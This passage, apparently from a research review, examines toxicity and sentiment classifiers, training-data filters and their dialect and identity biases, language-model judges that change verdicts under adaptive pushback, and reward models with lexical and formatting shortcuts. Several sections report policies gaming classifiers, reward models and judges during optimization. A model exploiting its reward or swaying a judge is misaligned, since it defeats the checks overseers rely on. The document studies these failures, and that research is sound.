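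Casper and colleagues tested something close to the second idea in an experiment on false statements. When they used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the policy learned to provoke violent, toxic text that made no factual claim, and the classifier labeled 95% of it false. They then had people label 20,000 statements written by the target model, with "neither true nor false" as a third option. Training the policy against a classifier built from these labels produced text about political topics that often attract misinformation. That looks like an improvement, although nobody checked how many of the statements were false.

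### Lowering the chance of rare toxic output

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble removing the last few bad outputs because it directly lowers the probability only of texts the policy writes during training. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance of being written each time the policy is sampled, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100,000 samples.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to produce low-scoring text, and train the main model to make that text less likely. The second model's target has the same form as the one Ziegler and colleagues created by accident when they reversed the sign of their reward.

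In a small test, a toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and the policy wrote at most two tokens after one fixed opening. An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a hand-made list, which consisted mostly of swear words. With so few tokens, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a listed word exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward. The word list makes the measurement precise but doesn't capture hostile text without swear words.

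Larger tests used longer replies and models with 135 million and about a billion parameters. The new method usually gave a better balance between average reward and the rate of very bad replies, despite making half as many updates to the main model. These tests scored replies with the same reward model used in training, a general model of human preferences, so any bad reply that it scored well would be neither penalized in training nor counted as bad in the results.

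*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and steers its choice of words with a RoBERTa classifier. This method lowered the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, without making the text less fluent. The scores came from Perspective rather than the steering classifier, so the test is somewhat more independent.

Comparing methods on rare outputs takes a lot of data. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 openings, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make extreme toxicity scores much more common relative to moderately high ones. But only 100 continuations per condition scored above the analysis cutoff, and the difference shrank by a factor of about 30 with 30,000 openings.

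## Toxicity classifiers as filters for training data and as graders of models

Developers can also use a toxicity classifier to filter a language model's training data. A language model learns mainly through pretraining, in which it predicts the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. Before pretraining, developers score each document with the classifier and drop those above a threshold. Filtering involves no search for extreme scores, so it doesn't lead to gibberish. But if the classifier wrongly flags some kind of harmless text, the model learns less about it.

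### How much of each dialect survives

Suppose a corpus contains a million harmless documents, 10,000 in African American English and the rest in White-aligned English. Suppose also that the filter flags 26% of the African American English documents and 4.5% of the others, the rates Sap and colleagues found for harmless tweets with one of their classifiers.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
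|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 2,600 | 44,550 |
| Kept | 7,400 (74%) | 945,450 (95.5%) |

The filter removes more than a quarter of the harmless documents in African American English, whose share of the harmless text falls from 1% to 0.78%. A developer might consider the filter acceptable because it removes only 4.7% of harmless documents overall.

The gap can be much wider for long documents. If a filter drops any page that contains a forbidden word, and a fraction $f$ of sentences contain one, it keeps a page of $k$ sentences with probability $(1-f)^k$, assuming the sentences are independent. It keeps 93% of 30-sentence pages if one sentence in 400 contains a forbidden word, but only 74% if one in 100 does, so a difference of less than one percentage point per sentence becomes 19 points per page.

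### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other language models. Its creators dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, which includes "sex". The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without this filter.

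The word list removed 8% of the corpus's pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to drop a page, because longer pages have more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of 22 kinds of identity mention, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to coincide with removal. In a small sample of removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions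 of same-sex marriage.

The differences by dialect were larger than in the example above. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are uncertain because the model that assigned the dialects was trained on tweets. Some of the removed pages also deserved removal. African American English makes up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so the list isn't the main reason the dialect is rare there.

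Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. Some later developers kept the lists but applied them to page addresses instead of text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks a page's address against 4.6 million blocked sites and a list of words weighted by severity. This filter could reject a medical page for a word in its address, but not for a word in its text.

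### Less toxic output, worse recognition of toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how filtering training data affects the resulting model. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one aspect of the training data at a time. For some of the models, they took a version of C4 made without the word list and filtered it with Perspective at different thresholds. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all the data.

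| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | no figure |
| The *least* toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

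Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before the recognition tests, but this extra training didn't make up for what the filter had removed. With the strictest filter, scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6 on two adversarial test sets, where obvious clues are less help. On the other two sets they fell by less than two points.

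The model trained on data with the least toxic pages removed scored highest at recognizing toxic text. Filtering out toxic text is therefore probably a mistake when building a moderation tool.

The drop in question-answering performance is harder to interpret, because stricter filters also leave less text to learn from, and the study had no control model trained with the same amount of text removed at random. The quantity of text can't be the whole explanation, though, since removing the least toxic 8% improved the answers. Toxic text can also be good text. Books had more profanity and sexual content than other sources but scored highly for quality.

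Removing 14% of the data by Perspective score reduced toxic output almost as much as removing 21% with the word list, so Perspective seems to be the more efficient filter. However, the comparison favored Perspective because it was also used to measure the toxicity of the output.

### Whose language the model learns less well

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used much stricter thresholds. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and others on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. C4 had already been filtered with the word list, and only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. The strictest filter still removed 78% of C4's documents, nearly all of which were more likely harmless than toxic according to their Perspective scores.

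This filter reduced toxicity as it is usually measured. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 17% for non-toxic openings and from 87% to 41% for toxic ones.

Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering the training data worsened a model's predictions. They used the model's loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. On the documents least likely to be toxic, the strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by 16%. On those most likely to be toxic, the loss rose by 0.9 and the typical probability fell by 59%. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as one less than a third of its size trained without the filter.

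The loss also rose unevenly across groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, but filtering raised it the most. The model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

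Loss can badly understate this kind of harm. Consider a filter on a model's output that accepts each text $x$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ and tries again after a rejection. The filtered model's probability for $x$ is then at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$, so for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{loss}_{\text{filtered}} \le \text{loss} + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the filter accepts only one in 100 million texts about female actors, the loss on a 500-token text rises by at most 18.4/500, or 0.037. The model would almost never write about these women, despite this small change in loss. Welbl and colleagues recommend the same caution with training filters, because a model trained to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same small loss and the same bias.

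Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, isolated the effect of dialect more cleanly by using pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. They applied four detoxification methods, all based on labels from Civil Comments, to a medium-sized GPT-2 instead of filtering a pretraining corpus. The closest to filtering was further training on comments that raters had marked as non-toxic.

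The three methods tested for perplexity made both White-aligned English and African American English harder for the model to predict, but the effect was larger for African American English. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model during generation. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, GeDi, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 at the strongest setting. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew steadily as the strength increased.

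Crowd workers then compared the models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Given an opening in African American English, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues used only 50 openings per dialect, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. But the direction matches Welbl and colleagues' results, which came from a different model and method.

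### The same tool as filter and grader

Welbl and colleagues say they filtered with Perspective because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". They therefore used the same tool to choose the training data and to grade the trained models. To check whether the improvement was real, they also had people rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters per continuation.

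The raters also found that filtering had reduced toxicity, but their ratings of individual continuations often differed from Perspective's scores. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 for the most heavily filtered one and 0.17 when the researchers also filtered that model's output. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 were harmless. One that scored 0.90 described a beer, and another that scored 0.95 advertised music lessons.

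As a model's output becomes less toxic, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier is no less accurate than before. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of the model's output is toxic, 89% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 14% are. Further reductions in the model's toxicity score then come mostly from removing harmless text.

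Identity terms appear in a growing share of the continuations that still score as toxic after filtering. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored as toxic, and in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Perspective scores also showed a dialect gap that human ratings did not. When prompted with tweets, the filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one continuation scored as toxic by Perspective if the tweet was in African American English, and 14% if it was in White-aligned English. Human toxicity ratings averaged 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, too close to distinguish with 100 samples per dialect.

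Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity exists throughout the field. Of the 241 papers in their survey, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. 83 others used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussions, and 18 critiqued it. Researchers also used its scores as training labels and then judged the resulting models by the same scores.

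When the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model, its errors can go unnoticed. Suppose that of every 1,000 texts, 40 are openly abusive, 30 are hostile in a way the classifier misses, and 50 are harmless but wrongly flagged. The classifier counts 90 as toxic. If filtering removes those 90 and a model learns to imitate the rest, the classifier gives the model a perfect score. But 30 of the remaining 910 texts are still hostile, and the measured improvement includes the removal of 50 harmless ones.

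Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how strong this effect is. Their counts show that classifiers were commonly used both as filters and as graders, but not how often both uses applied to the same model. The best direct evidence is still Welbl and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, which found that the circular score exaggerated some problems and hid others, though the overall reduction in toxicity was real.

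### Grades that changed with the grader

A different problem arises when the grader changes. The sentence beginnings in RealToxicityPrompts came with Perspective scores from 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored them in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, although those counts give 46%.

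They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models scored differently and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' original scores were close, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top.

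A new detoxification method can therefore seem better than an old one only because a more lenient version of Perspective scored it. This may partly explain why untrained GPT-2 large seemed twice as toxic in Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper as in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* from 2025. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts at the same time, which won't be possible with Perspective after it closes.

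Detoxify's scores can mislead even though a downloaded copy of the classifier doesn't change. When Zhou used it to grade four language models, extremely toxic outputs at first seemed surprisingly common compared with moderately toxic ones. This pattern was an artifact of scores piling up just below 1, the highest possible probability, and it disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds.

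### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Newer filters target knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first checked each document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data without further checks. In the two-stage version, a trained classifier then selected which of the others to remove.

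In the final part of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, but the classifier approved almost half of these, so only 5.0% were removed. C4 removed any page that contained a listed word, whereas here the classifier checks those pages and can keep harmless ones.

The second stage can't recover documents that the word list misses, because a document that discusses the subject only in unlisted terms never reaches the classifier. Misspellings, new terminology and indirect descriptions could all cause this, much as insults without insulting words escape a toxicity filter. The classifier also misses some of the documents it receives. If the word list catches 95% of the relevant documents and the classifier recognizes 90% of those, the filter removes 85.5% of the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary in order to miss less,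 and used the word list alone for most of the training data.

Dialect and identity terms are probably a smaller problem here because the listed words are technical. The harmless text most likely to be removed by mistake is ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities, and they partly protected scientific coverage by replacing removed documents with ones the classifier had approved.

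The filtered models did not regain the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports better results from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, even with imperfect labels. That would avoid losing a long page because of one passage. Its classifier still targets text related to a dangerous ability, and such text doesn't always teach that ability, just as a rude word isn't always an insult.

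### When a crude filter is worth using

Toxicity classifiers used to filter pretraining data remove some harmless text by mistake, and these errors fall heavily on dialects and subjects that were already rare, where each lost page matters more. The main argument for filtering is that a pretraining corpus is far too large for people to read, so some errors are unavoidable. A model can also learn a subject from the pages that remain, so losing a few percent of harmless text would hardly matter if the losses were random.

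Mild filtering doesn't avoid the trade-off. When Longpre and colleagues removed only documents with toxicity scores above 0.95, about 2% of C4, the model's toxic output didn't fall.

For toxicity, filtering a model's output is often better than filtering its training data. Welbl and colleagues had a model trained on unfiltered data write up to four continuations, and used a separate classifier to choose one with a low score. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts on non-toxic openings fell to 5%, compared with 17% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. An output filter can make the same mistakes about dialect and identity, but a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Unfiltered training data also includes the examples of abuse that a model needs to recognize or discuss it.

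That reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download, because users can switch off an output filter. The aim there is to keep the model from learning the material at all, and that may be worth losing some harmless biology. Filtering training data for toxicity is harder to justify this way, because a model that knows less about abuse isn't necessarily less likely to offend.

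Developers who do filter can at least measure whose text they remove. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the word-list filter, so anyone can check which pages it removed. A developer could make the same comparison before training, by dialect and by subject, while the threshold is still easy to change.

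## Whether language-model judges and reward models still score by words

Many of the classifiers in earlier experiments were small models that learned about toxicity or sentiment from one or two labelled datasets. Developers now build scorers on large language models, which are trained on far more text and can often follow written instructions. If lexical shortcuts were mainly a defect of small models, these newer scorers should have few.

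### Three newer kinds of scorer

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a text and a written policy, then gives a verdict. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their judges Perspective's definition of toxicity and rules for hard cases, such as treating strong criticism as non-toxic by default. Each judge returned 1 for toxic or 0 for non-toxic. A developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. But a bare verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. The probability of the verdict token can serve as a rough score, but many companies no longer reveal these probabilities, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta.

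A guard model is a model trained specifically for moderation, often to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's moderation service, which filters ChatGPT, scores text separately for categories such as hate, harassment and self-harm. A website can choose its own thresholds, but it can't rewrite the category definitions because they come from training.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked which one is better. It gives each answer $A$ a single number $r_A$, and training usually adjusts these numbers to fit

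$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer $A$. Only this difference matters, so a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another. The score also has no written definition. It combines whatever made people prefer one answer, including helpfulness, politeness and safety.

### Five commercial services

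*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest outside test of moderation services. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table covers two of them: Civil Comments, whose comments are fairly long and explicit, and ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements rarely contain slurs.

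| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, toxic missed | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, toxic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the toxic statements. With that correction, every service except Google's missed more than half of them.

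Perspective missed three quarters of the toxic ToxiGen statements partly because of its threshold. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would probably have separated toxic from harmless statements better. The good results on Civil Comments may also overstate how well the services perform, because the auditors kept only comments on which all annotators agreed.

The errors varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Across services, false positives were especially common in text about Black and LGBTQ people. The services often missed hate against disabled people, particularly when it was indirect.

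Such differences could arise because the texts about some groups were harder to judge, so the auditors swapped words for marginalized groups with words for the corresponding dominant groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used Dixon and colleagues' templates and real posts from a third dataset, HateXplain. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, seven years after Jigsaw had reported the same problem. The effect for "LGBTQ+" was only 0.05, so the scores depended on the particular word as well as the group. Words for Latinx people mostly scored slightly lower than words for White people. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

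The auditors also estimated how much each word contributed to an error by masking different combinations of words and rescoring the text. "Gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, while "lucky" and "health" contributed most to its false negatives. They ran this analysis only on errors, so it doesn't show how often the same words contributed to correct classifications.

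They then read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Negation accounted for at most 5% of any service's false positives. That looks like progress since HateCheck, though the share also depends on how many negated sentences the datasets contained. The auditors also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful.

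### Older and newer scorers on the same posts

The audit didn't include a language-model judge, so it can't show whether one would have done better. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, compared both kinds of scorer on 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. The posts were about video games, mainly romance games aimed at women. The table gives F1 scores for toxic posts.

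| Scorer | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as judge | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The best judges did far better than either moderation service. Size alone can't explain the improvement, because GPT-4o did much worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. On Reddit, GPT-4o found only 10% of the toxic posts, and GPT-4o mini found 78%.

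The judges and Perspective were tested on the same posts and labels, but they received different information. The annotators had decided that swearing or complaining about a game did not make a post toxic unless it also attacked someone. The judges received instructions and five examples, which could help them apply that standard, while Perspective had only its training. Some of Perspective's errors may therefore reflect a different standard rather than a lexical shortcut. A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain them, because the researchers used the thresholds that gave Perspective its best F1 on these posts.

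Newer judges still make some familiar mistakes. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues tested eight judges on 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, had an F1 of 0.76. It flagged 32 of the 654 posts that people had labelled non-toxic:

| What the wrongly flagged post did | Posts |
|---|---|
| Criticized AI products or companies with profanity or strong words | 13 |
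| Disagreed with the other side without insults | 9 |
| Joked, quoted someone or talked about its own author | 7 |
| Reported harassment by the other side | 3 |

The first row is consistent with a judge that still over-flags swearing, but doesn't prove it. The row also covers strong words that aren't profanity, and the researchers don't report how many harmless posts with such language the judge handled correctly. Thirteen errors would be a rate of 13% if the sample had 100 of these posts, but about 4% if it had 300, which is no higher than the judge's error rate on harmless posts in general. The prompt also said that strong criticism is non-toxic, so the judge failed to apply that rule in these cases, whatever the reason.

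GPT-5.4-mini also missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts. Ten used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often calling it "slop". Two used a derogatory label such as "AI bro" in otherwise neutral text. A judge that only matched rude words would probably have flagged some of these, so the misses suggest that the model distinguished criticism from abuse differently than the annotators did.

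### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge may also respond to things outside the text it is judging. *Jagged Judges* reports tests of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on tasks that included labelling ToxiGen statements. The researchers first made changes that added no information. They repeated the question, added a random string of 64 characters to the instructions, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

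This is mildly reassuring about gibberish, but the string was random, not found through a trigger search. The researchers also deliberately avoided paraphrasing, because even a small change in wording can change the meaning. So their results don't show whether a judge would give the same verdict on a reworded comment.

Pushback had a much larger effect. The researchers challenged each verdict for ten turns and counted how often the judge's final verdict differed from its first. Repeated mild doubt changed 19% of the yes-or-no verdicts on ToxiGen. A false claim that other reviewers disagreed changed 25%, and a second language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 69%.

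These rates are for statements the researchers chose because they were borderline. The simpler kinds of pressure changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts on a random sample from a safety dataset than on that dataset's borderline items, but the adaptive arguments were just as effective on the random sample. The researchers did not compare the models with people, so it is unclear whether people would have changed fewer verdicts.

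Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under adaptive arguments. A fairly accurate judge that gives in at random would be expected to produce similar figures. If 70% of its verdicts are right and pressure reverses a random selection of them, 70% of the reversals will turn a right answer into a wrong one. So the figures show that the judges didn't use the challenge to correct themselves, but not that correct verdicts were easier to overturn.

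Most moderation systems use a single verdict from the judge, with no step for disputing it, so the 2% to 9% range is more relevant to them. The larger figures would matter for an automated appeals process in which a commenter, or a language model acting for them, could dispute the decision.

### Scoring every token

Reward models score any answer, so researchers can test every one-token answer instead of searching for a few extreme ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten openly available reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

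Two reward models from one developer gave their highest scores to quite different words. The one built on Gemma ranked words such as "LOVE", "wonder" and "HOPE" highest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "LIFE", "imagination" and "Opportunity" further down. These are all sensible answers, and across the ten models, positive words generally scored higher than negative ones.

The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but "blacks" was also near the bottom of its list. The bottom of the Llama-based model's list was mostly fragments of computer code, along with "homosexual" and "homosexuals". Of all 128,000 tokens, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, just above a piece of code for testing software.

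A group's name may score low because it is an odd answer to the question, as most nouns would be, and not because the model treats the group as a bad thing. But when Christian and colleagues used a gradient search to find short replies with the lowest scores, "Jews" turned up for both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing", so the model is probably penalizing the word for appearing at all. They suspect that identity terms appeared too often in the rejected answers during training, much as "gay" appeared too often in toxic Wikipedia comments. They couldn't check this because the training data are poorly documented.

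They also compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. The users ranked the item "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

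The reward models agreed with each other only moderately. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, this means that two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a reward model and the users agreed on about 65%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. Developers who swap one highly rated reward model for another may therefore train towards noticeably different preferences.

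Formatting also affected the score. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at 4.6, but a search for longer replies found that "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which many chatbots use for bold type, scored about 9.0. Under the formula above, the difference would imply almost 90-to-1 odds that people prefer the version with asterisks. The search also found a 9.7-point answer to a similar question that praised "authentic Love" in ungrammatical fragments and ended with "Cheers friend!", much like the class impressions built from older sentiment classifiers.

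One-word replies are unusual, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how these scores affect a model trained with a KL penalty.

### Rewording whole answers

A test on full answers is closer to how developers use reward models. *reWordBench* (2025), also from Meta, starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The researchers edited the inputs in ways that should leave the better answer ahead, and checked whether it still got the higher score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 kinds of edit, which include paraphrases, typing errors, and converting text to speech and back.

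Even minor edits made leading reward models considerably less accurate, and some fell well below 50%. Accuracy that far below chance means that some edits consistently shifted the scores in favor of the worse answer, since random noise could only lower accuracy towards 50%. The models must therefore have been responding to something in the wording or format itself.

Some of the edits may have changed more than the wording. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* notes that the more natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, don't always preserve the meaning perfectly. A reward model could also reasonably score an answer lower for typing errors, so a lower score after an edit is a mistake only if it causes the model to rank a worse answer above a better one.

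Training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer can reduce the problem. In *reWordBench*, this roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult set of chat questions and also helped with kinds of edits the model hadn't been trained on.

### Bigger reward models and more data

None of these tests isolates the effect of size. The moderation services and judges also differ in training data and design, and the reward models come from several developers. Research on over-optimization offers cleaner comparisons because researchers can vary a reward model's size or the amount of training data while keeping the task the same.

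The standard experiment dates from 2022, when Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, optimized a policy against a proxy, and measured the gold score as the policy drifted from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score is

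$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point and the gain there:

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. If a better proxy reduces $b$ to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 3.1. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimization, but the gold score still peaks and then falls. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the gain is gone once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

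Later work supports the benefit of larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the 2022 study as finding that larger proxies led to higher gold scores and that policy size had little effect, though only two policy sizes were compared. It also cites a comparison of models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model. The 2024 paper reports that lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as answer length. This is the most direct evidence here that small models are more prone to shortcuts, although length isn't a lexical shortcut. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

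The amount of preference data a proxy learns from also matters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their scaling law, which accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance across proxy sizes and noise levels.

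A gold model can't expose a lexical shortcut that it shares with the proxy. If both overrate the same word, a policy that overuses the word will raise both scores, and this will look like a real improvement. The asterisks around "LOVE" could be an example. These experiments can therefore show that a larger proxy matches the gold model more closely, but not that it has fewer of the faults they share.

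The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that a judge that reasons better isn't necessarily more resistant to over-optimization when used as a reward. It also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write short stories, using rewards from a language-model judge that scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original leveled off early, at around 55% to 65%. They attribute this to the model exploiting the judge's biases, though they don't trace it to particular words.

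Results improved when the judge compared pairs of stories and used a new criterion added every 100 training steps. The win rate then reached about 75%, and human readers preferred the new stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The judge was a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model from before training, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger or more capable judge.

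## What these failures show about learned value concepts

The failures of toxicity and sentiment classifiers bear on a larger dispute about whether an AI could learn human values well enough to pursue them safely. A value concept is a model's internal stand-in for something people care about, such as harm or kindness. A pessimist can point to the sentiment classifier that rated gibberish as 99.97% positive and argue as follows:

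1. Researchers trained a classifier on a human concept by giving it labelled examples.
2. Optimization then found texts that the classifier rates very highly and people reject.
3. Therefore, concepts that models learn from examples break under strong optimization.
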